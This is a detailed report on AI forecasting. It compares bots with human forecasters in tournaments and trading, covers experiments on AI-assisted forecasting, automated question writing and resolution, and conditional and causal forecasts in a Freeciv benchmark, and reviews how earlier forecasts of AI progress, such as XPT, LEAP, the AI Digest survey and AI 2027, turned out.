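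Two other live benchmarks, FutureX and Prophet Arena, are more useful for comparing AI systems with one another. On FutureX, the scaffold can make a large difference even when the model stays the same. Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* lists several systems built on GPT-5.4. The best, Milkyway, scored 60.9 overall, while Flash-Searcher scored 45.3. This third-party table covers a single week, so the exact gap may not last.

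Prophet Arena provides some evidence that training improves models' forecasts. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that Foresight-32B, a fairly small model trained on past questions, reached first place in the live sports category. This result supports the backtests in which training helped small models, but success in sports may not carry over to politics or technology.

### Trading profits

Some developers point to money they have made on prediction markets. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio, which started at $100,000, had gained 6% since June 2026. It also reports that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

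The 6% gain is weak evidence if we don't know how many bets FutureSearch made and how large they were. Ignoring fees, a trader with no skill who makes 100 independent bets of $1,000 each at fair, even odds will gain at least $6,000 about 31% of the time.

Luck alone is a much less likely explanation for the Preseen developer's return. If every price were fair, a trader's chance of multiplying the starting money by 55,000 would be at most 1 in 55,000, whatever the betting strategy. If hundreds of thousands of people opened small accounts and gambled recklessly, a few might succeed, and journalists would hear about those few. But few people bet that way, so the developer's system probably found mispriced contracts.

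That still doesn't measure how accurate its forecasts are in general, because profit also depends on the size of the bets. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader correctly believes the chance is 50%. Her expected Brier score is only 0.01 better than the market's. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, she should stake about 17% of her money on each such bet. Her money would then typically grow by about 2% per bet, turning $35 into $1.94 million after about 535 bets. If she staked half her money each time, she would typically lose more than 99% of it within 100 bets, even though her forecasts were just as good.

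In practice, she couldn't keep increasing her bets like this. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a trader can often put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced market before the price corrects. The Preseen developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat his return because his system had already taken most of the easy money, and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

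Speed helps in trading because a program can check hundreds of markets a week and react to news before the price moves, while a person might spend hours finding and analysing one mispriced contract. A trader can also skip every question where the market seems right, whereas a tournament scores everyone on a common set of questions. A system can therefore make money even if its forecasts are worse than market prices on average. Preseen shows that trading and tournament results can differ, because it missed the top five in the summer Cup despite its developer's trading fortune.

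Bots may have a particular advantage in finance, where there is a lot of data. A Preseen bot beat every human entrant in Market Pulse, a Metaculus finance tournament. Alexander's best guess in July was that the top bots were very slightly better than the top human forecasters at finance and very slightly worse at everything else.

Developers could provide more convincing evidence by naming their accounts in advance and publishing every bet, including those from accounts that lost money. The complete record would show whether the profits came from many independent forecasts or a few large bets.

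### What short contests cannot show

The Cup covers about four months, and the spring FutureEval questions resolved within about five. Over such short periods, a forecaster often needs only to find the latest figures and assume that little will change. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved "no". Current information is less useful for forecasts over several years, because trends can reverse and new institutions or technologies can appear.

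People also differ in how quickly their accuracy declines as the horizon gets longer. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters were as accurate 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead. A bot that matches the Pros over three months might do worse or better than them over three years.

Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over AI when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. Testing it will also be awkward because developers keep replacing their models, so hardly anyone will still be using today's version of a bot when its forecasts for 2030 resolve.

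It is also too early to know whether bots will beat the best people by a wide margin. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be and people are already close to that limit. The bot team's score should stay near zero if they are right and become clearly positive if the bots are still improving. The 2026 results fit both possibilities, and telling them apart may take several more seasons. Given the margins of error in those results, a 5-point lead for the bots would have been statistically significant in spring but not in summer.

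## Experiments on assisted forecasting, question writing and conditional forecasts

People compete against bots in the tournaments, but many forecasters work with language models instead. A few experiments have tested whether this makes the forecasters more accurate. Researchers have also automated writing and resolving questions, and have started to test conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under a given condition.

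### People with an AI assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, describe an experiment from November 2023 in which 991 paid online participants forecast six quantities for December. These included the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, and the bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing speed. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots:

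- The "superforecasting" assistant was GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt based on Tetlock's advice, such as starting from base rates.
- The deliberately poor assistant was the same model with a prompt telling it to be overconfident and neglect base rates.
- The control group's chatbot was an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023, so it couldn't look up current figures. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the true value, limited the effect of extreme errors, and put the six questions on a common scale (lower is better):

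| Group | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Superforecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Poor assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, the superforecasting assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the poor assistant reduced it by 28%. This is surprising because the poor assistant's own forecasts were worse on every question. For example, its forecast of the number of migrants was 471% too high, while the superforecasting assistant's was 20% too high.

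The bitcoin question had a large effect on this result. Many people in the other two groups gave answers that were far too low, and some seem to have confused the hash rate with bitcoin's price. The median answer in the poor assistant's group was about 100,000 times higher, which was closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced the error by about 40% and the poor assistant by just under 30%. The researchers tried leaving the question out only after seeing the data, so the explanation is plausible but needs to be tested in a new experiment.

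People with the poor assistant also did better on two other questions, about the number of commercial flights and a stock index, so they can't simply have copied its answers. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model helps in itself.

The experiment showed no sign that assistance helped weaker forecasters more than stronger ones. It also tested whether assistance made the crowd less accurate, since people who consult the same model may make the same mistakes. The results don't settle this, because the group with the poor assistant had the most accurate median forecasts when the bitcoin question was included and the least accurate when it was excluded.

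The experiment had no group without a chatbot and didn't test whether people improved on the AI's own forecasts. It shows only that the best models of late 2023 helped ordinary people more than a weak chatbot did. The researchers warned that any human contribution might be temporary, as it was in chess. They said people could improve a chess computer's play from about 1994 to 2004, but after that computers were much stronger than people.

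### Adding a person to a stronger system

There is much less evidence on whether people improve the forecasts of newer systems. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot with 78 people from Berkeley, California. They worked in teams of three but gave individual forecasts on Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 had one of four models, ranging from a small Llama model to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

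| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| "Automators", who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| "Validators", who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

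The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. The Validators did worse than someone who always answered 50%, so they must often have been confidently wrong. According to Ming, they used the model to support their own reasoning instead of challenging it.

The Cyborgs did better than each of the four models, but this is weak evidence that people can improve on AI. There were only nine Cyborgs, and Ming defined the styles after the experiment. Teammates worked together, so their results weren't independent. Ming doesn't say which models the Cyborgs used. Anyone who copied the Polymarket price would have scored about as well as the Cyborgs, and Ming mentions no check for this. Ming also had to exclude a participant with a negative Brier score, which is impossible, so the data contained at least one error. A larger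 trial with an analysis planned in advance is in preparation.

In theory, a person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its forecasts if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the AI's probabilities are typically off by 10 percentage points and the person's by 20. Giving the person's forecast a small weight will improve on the AI alone if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. A plain average would improve on the AI alone only if the correlation were below −0.25, so that they tended to err in opposite directions. The person's judgment can therefore help or hurt depending on how much weight it gets, and people who are free to overrule the AI may give their own judgment too much.

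*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) studies when combining human and AI judgment reliably helps. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a fixed rule for combining them. Its ForecastBench data come from the 500 members of the public who took part in 2024, so it can't show what an expert would add.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for "Superforecasters plus AI". That may be right, but no trial seems to have tested it with the leading systems of 2026. A good test would compare the AI alone, the experts alone and a combination of the two on the same questions. Metaculus could do this with little extra work by averaging the forecasts of its bot and Pro teams.

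### Writing questions automatically

Bosse and colleagues, who work at FutureSearch, built the system that wrote its own questions in late 2025. It works in five steps:

1. The system starts from 2,500 "seeds", most of them recent news articles and the rest forecasts of company revenue. Without seeds, language models tend to repeat themselves or propose vague topics.
2. An AI agent researches each seed on the web and drafts up to seven rough questions. Without the research, models would ask, for example, whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when it had already moved to 2026.
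3. Another agent defines the terms, sets the dates, names a source for the answer and summarises the current situation.
4. Separate agents check whether the question rewards research and judgment, whether it is ambiguous, and whether an AI agent will be able to resolve it. A question must get the top rating on all three checks. A fourth agent makes a quick forecast, which shows whether the answer is already obvious.
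5. A program groups questions with similar wording, and a language model removes the duplicates.

The agents drafted 14,073 questions, and 1,499 were left after the checks, or about one in nine.

Human forecasters rated 149 of the questions. They accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. An expert tried to resolve 100 randomly chosen questions and had to annul three. The 95% interval for the system's annulment rate is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the rate may be no lower than Metaculus's 8%.

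Better models also scored better on these questions, as they should if the questions test forecasting skill. Brier scores ranged from 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Questions about whether a large institution's announced plan would happen within three months were common and easier than they looked, because the answer was almost always no. Overall, 29% of the questions resolved yes, while the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%.

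Bosse and colleagues then used 500 of the questions to test whether it helps to research and forecast three to five subquestions first. Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 with this method. The improvement fell just short of statistical significance, and the subquestion research took place two days later, so it may have included newer information.

### Fixing a vague question

The instructions for the agent that refines questions include the example "Will Putin and Zelensky meet before 2026?" This wording leaves it unclear whether they would have met if they held a video call, attended the same summit without speaking, or negotiated through mediators in separate rooms. It also doesn't specify when the period starts or who decides whether they met.

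A better version asks: "Between October 15 and December 31, 2025 (UTC), will Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky hold talks in person?" It also needs resolution criteria:

- It resolves yes if Reuters or the Associated Press reports that the two men took part in the same conversation in the same room, with or without other people.
- Phone calls, video calls and talks between their representatives don't count.
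- It resolves no if neither agency has reported such a meeting by January 7, 2026.

The last rule works because news agencies would certainly report such a meeting. It would be a bad rule for an obscure event, which could happen without news coverage.

The new question is clear, but it may not be what the asker wanted to know. Someone interested in whether the war is ending would learn more from a question about a ceasefire. The same instructions suggest replacing "Will China and Taiwan go to war?" with a question about whether either side fires more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. The replacement is much easier to resolve, but a naval blockade with no missiles would resolve it as "no".

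### Resolving questions automatically

Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro searched for the answer to each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion when they disagreed, which happened on 131 of the 1,499 questions. The expert who checked 100 results found four errors. The system gave the wrong answer to two questions and should have annulled two others. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

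If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, a forecaster with perfect foresight will have a Brier score of 0.02 instead of zero. That is more than the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on these questions. The ranking is more reliable than this suggests, because every model is scored against the same wrong answers.

The three Gemini copies shared some mistakes. They would not have annulled any questions, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the source was allowed. The agents also had trouble with long PDFs and with websites that require filling in a form.

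Confirming that an event didn't happen is particularly difficult. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they relied on web searches. Finding no report of such additions doesn't prove that there were none, so someone has to check the list itself.

Automatic resolution still saves a lot of work. The expert needed 13 minutes per question even with AI help, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

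### Deciding what to ask

Good Judgment is less impressed by AI-written questions. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, the company describes questions that Gemini and Grok drafted about an armed conflict. The models assumed that information would be available when it might not be, and Grok's questions often couldn't resolve until long after the fighting was over. These problems are compatible with the FutureSearch results, because that system researches each topic and discards most of its drafts. Good Judgment also says that no benchmark measures how well a forecaster works out what to ask. The FutureSearch checks don't measure whether an answer would help anyone make a decision.

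One way to measure a question's usefulness is by how much its answer would change a forecast that matters. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which showed how much each answer would change their forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, by this measure, the average interview-based question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The measure depends on eight people's opinions rather than on outcomes, so it can't show that they would be right to change their forecasts.

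### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional question asks how likely an event Y is if another event X happens. A causal question asks how likely Y would be if someone made X happen without changing anything that came before it. Statisticians write these probabilities as P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)). They can differ when a common cause affects both events.

Alexander gives the example of a Democratic win in the 2026 US elections and a bad economy in 2027. A weak economy in 2026 could make both more likely. Suppose the economy in 2026 is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the election result has no effect on the economy:

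| Economy in 2026 | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 40% | 10% |

Two-thirds of Democratic wins then happen in a weak economy, so the chance of a bad economy after a win is two-thirds of 60% plus one-third of 10%, or 43%. After a loss it is 22.5%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but reading them as causal would wrongly suggest that electing Democrats hurts the economy. If the winner were chosen at random, the chance of a bad economy would be 35% whichever party won.

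Conditional questions are harder to score than ordinary ones because a forecast counts only if the condition comes true. Prediction markets have to refund the bets when it doesn't. A causal question normally can't resolve at all, because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise.

FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that its system forecasts both branches together so that they stay coherent. For example, if Democrats have a 60% chance of winning, and the chance of a bad economy is 43% if they win and 22.5% if they lose, the overall chance of a bad economy must be 0.6 × 43% + 0.4 × 22.5%, or about 35%. Forecasting each branch separately could easily give figures that don't add up, but even coherent forecasts can be wrong.

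An AI could also estimate a causal effect by making separate forecasts for each possible combination of common causes. In the example, the chance of a bad economy is 60% whoever wins if the 2026 economy was weak, and 10% whoever wins if it was strong, so the apparent effect disappears. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people but feasible for an AI. The method fails if it leaves out an important common cause, and he knows of no studies of how well it works.

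In November 2026, Alexander reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea. The institute doesn't seem to have published the result, so this evidence is second-hand, and it's unclear how large the difference was or which models it tested. Experts Alexander spoke to at the institute thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected gradual improvement. The institute is now preparing a new benchmark experiment.

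### Replaying a strategy game

Researchers can observe alternative histories by simulating them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. The computer plays all the civilisations. Forecasters get a report on the first 60 turns, which in the published example includes maps and about 300 lines of tables. They then forecast the state of the game at intervals from turn 90 to turn 270. One question is whether a civilisation called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

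The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions from 11 game worlds, and 2,310 questions that ask for a range of values instead of a probability. The answers can't leak because they exist only in the simulation. To check that the models could read the reports, the researchers asked them about facts already stated there, and the models made few mistakes.

The models did much worse at forecasting. Among the nine that Lee and colleagues compare most closely, Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. The average was 0.205 at turn 90 and 0.287 at turn 210, so at the longer distance the models would have done better by always answering 50%. They also underestimated disasters. At the longest horizons, about half of the civilisations' treasuries fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts, when only about 10% should have.

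There is no useful human comparison yet. Ten people tried 24 of the questions that ask for a range of values, and their average forecast did no better than treating every range as equally likely.

To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy a saved game, change one thing and let the game continue. They have tried switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. For all nine models, telling them about the change moved their forecasts closer, on average, to what happened in the altered game. This is a modest achievement, since a model could improve its forecast of the civilisation's treasury just by adding 500 to it.

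The switch to a republic made Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts much worse, although it improved the other models' forecasts. Claude's Brier score was 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with a placebo condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the switch. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was reacting to the change itself rather than to the word "if". They don't explain why it differed from the other models.

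The game also involves chance, so a single replay can't show how much of the difference between two histories comes from the change. The researchers suggest replaying each starting point many times and comparing forecasts with how often each outcome occurs. They also plan to test ordinary conditional questions by looking at which events occur together across many games, but they haven't released that part, so the benchmark can't yet show whether models confuse conditional and causal questions.

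Models that ranked higher on the game's yes-or-no questions also tended to rank higher on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions, with a correlation of 0.43 across 30 models. The correlation was 0.63 for turn 90 but only 0.17 for turn 210. Even the stronger correlation may mostly reflect that newer models do better at many tasks, since the game scores correlated about as well with a general index of AI capability.

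Freeciv also has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow simple strategies, while people and governments change their strategies. Alexander argues that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might still be similar in the game and in the real world, but nobody has shown this yet. Researchers could test it by asking models, before a randomised trial ends, to forecast the results with and without the treatment.

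## How past forecasts about AI turned out

Few of the big questions about AI have resolved, but smaller ones have, such as how well models would do on a maths test by a certain date. Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores and revenue more often than they have overestimated them.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another along the way. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute graded them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* These are the average probabilities that the two groups had given to what happened in AI:

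| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they too thought each outcome less likely than not.

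Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, after underestimating it in AI. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may therefore have done better on AI partly because they were generally optimistic about their own technology, as well as because they knew more about it.

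Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so a person could do well overall while badly underestimating AI. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the method that extended the trend.

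The correlations between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of the chance of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy did not indicate whose views on long-run risk to trust, as the institute had hoped it would. A real but modest relationship could still exist, because 38 questions measure each person's accuracy only roughly, and random error pulls correlations towards zero. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

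Participants also seem to have underestimated spending. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert $60 million. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the most expensive run already cost about $60 million in 2023. One of the tournament's teams had reasoned that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. It was sensible to expect that to continue, but the expectation proved wrong because companies were about to start spending much more.

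### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group created the MATH test, had run a smaller contest a year earlier. He offered prizes of $5,000 per question on the platform Hypermind for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. He graded the first set of forecasts in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022).

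In August 2021, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. They slightly underestimated progress on a video-recognition test and slightly overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the model.

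The MATH result depended partly on timing. The Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%, came out on the day the question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But they hadn't expected the score to pass 50% until around 2025, so they underestimated progress either way.

Some forecasters blamed Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range they could enter, but that can't be the main explanation. Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

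Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH record rose to 69.6%, close to the middle of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters got MATH about right but missed badly on MMLU again, even though they had an extra month of information.

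Steinhardt also checked his reasoning, which few forecasters do. He had correctly expected larger models and better step-by-step reasoning to raise the MATH score, but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. A good result on only two questions could easily have been luck, but getting most of the reasons right makes that less likely.

He couldn't yet grade the 2022 tournament's forecasts for 2024, so he compared them with newer ones from Metaculus. The AI experts looked better than the superforecasters, and the institute's grading later confirmed this. One cause was that some participants knew more about recent results than others. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters put the top of their range for the MATH benchmark in 2024 at 55%, apparently without knowing that Minerva had just scored 50%. Another participant commented that he had stayed out of the MMLU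 question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys. Its 339 experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) answer the same questions as superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the forecasts are for 2030 or 2040. Of the few that can be checked, several already look too low.

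Late in 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results.

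Panelists probably misjudged the underlying rate of progress by less than the several years suggested by the gap between 14% and 33%. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The best earlier models had solved only one each, but between them they had solved three different problems. A score of five out of 15 has a 95% interval from roughly 15% to 58%, so it is an imprecise measure of the model's ability. The question also resolves on the highest score that any model achieves, so a lucky score is more likely to decide it when many models take the test. Panelists should have allowed for both the small test set and the effect of taking the highest score.

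In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. METR expresses the length as the time a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' forecast implied that the record would double about every seven months, but it doubled in under three weeks. One jump is weak evidence about the trend, but it left the record only about 20 minutes short of the experts' forecast, with almost eight months to go.

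Superforecasters expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. Assuming most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In the earlier survey from late 2025, by contrast, experts tended to predict more progress when the two groups disagreed. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their expectation of AI's impact by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as experts did.

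Forecasts also differed widely within each group, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Once more questions resolve, the institute plans to examine what the most accurate people believe about the other questions, which may be more useful than comparing group medians again.

Some LEAP questions will be awkward to grade. The one on AGI depends on what panelists will later agree on, and such wording is easy to misreport. The institute revised its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after a forum writer called titotal explained an error in how it had handled a similarly framed question.

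### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people took part. They were mostly junior AI professionals who expected dramatic progress. Half thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI published the results:

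| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
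| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI concluded that the benchmark forecasts were mostly right, but they look less accurate when the predicted gains are compared with the actual gains. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecaster expected a rise of 16 points, and the score rose by 9. The forecasts were too low on Cybench (27 points expected, 47 actual) and OSWorld (36 expected, 48 actual). The errors went in both directions, so the group had no strong general bias on benchmarks.

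The starting values changed when OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey, raising the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. About a third of entrants had already answered by then, so the medians mix forecasts made with very different information. The outcome for RE-Bench is also uncertain, because it comes from a model that was tested on only five of the seven tasks.

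Some of the reasons forecasters gave for their answers help to explain the misses. Many expected companies to keep quiet about high Cybench scores, which would suggest their models were good at cyberattacks. Many also expected revenue to double or triple each year, and the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But even if they had started from the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, tripling it would have given only $19 billion, while actual revenue grew nearly fivefold.

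Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. They gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for a similar rise for autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. (OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion.) The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill. Forecasters gave the weapons rise a low probability because they doubted that models would invent new threats and didn't expect them to give much help to people with only basic training.

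Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate, even though a year of fast progress would be expected to favor those with earlier dates. Because people with later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well, the results fit their dates too. This undermines an inference in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, where the AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, writes that the benchmark results would "naively indicate" that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the group's median date.

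The AI Futures Project also produced AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities then surge. Three of its staff did well in the survey. Of the 413 entrants on the leaderboard, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. The three gained most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than forecast. They did worst on benchmarks where they had expected too much progress.

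It is unlikely that all three finished in the top tenth by luck. However, the project reports only staff who took part and agreed to be named. Eli Lifland, another author of AI 2027, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method. That was proper, but one of the scenario's main forecasters therefore has no public rank.

### AI 2027

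By autumn 2026, about 18 months of the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, could be compared with events. According to an AI Futures Project update cited by Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, real developments had moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario. At that pace, the first 18 months covered about 13 to 16 months of the scenario, and an event that the scenario places 30 months after publication would happen after 33 to 43 months.

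This is a good result for such an aggressive scenario, but the project graded its own work, and combining unlike developments into a single pace requires judgment. Revenue, for instance, grew faster than the scenario predicted. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

AI 2027 describes the outcome its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so they should have expected progress at somewhat below 100% of the scenario's pace. The grades so far also cover only the period before the scenario's distinctive prediction, which is that automated AI research will make progress accelerate sharply. That prediction could still fail after an accurate first 18 months.

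### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, compared many of these forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

He includes his own errors. As a LEAP panelist in 2025, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The record was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, but puts the actual score at 53% at the end of 2025 (the Forecasting Research Institute's figure was 33%). Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic together would be earning $90 billion a year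 by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points instead of on a logarithmic scale. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects another two-point gain from 10% will be far too low.

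The first of these reasons also weakens his ranking of groups. If the two trends were equally plausible, a forecast halfway between them was reasonable and just happened to turn out badly. The people who predicted the faster trend will look like good forecasters over a period in which it continued, whether or not their reasons were good.

Grading forecasts before their deadline also biases the tally towards "too slow". Suppose one person predicts a score of 30% for December and another predicts 60%, and by October the record is 40%. The first person is already wrong, but the second could still be right. If the year ends at 45%, both will have missed by 15 points, yet a review in October would have counted only the underestimate. Several of Todd's examples are forecasts for the end of 2026. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion, which he suspects is too high, couldn't yet count as a miss.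 This bias can't explain the FrontierMath result, where the record came close to his figure for 2030 four years early.

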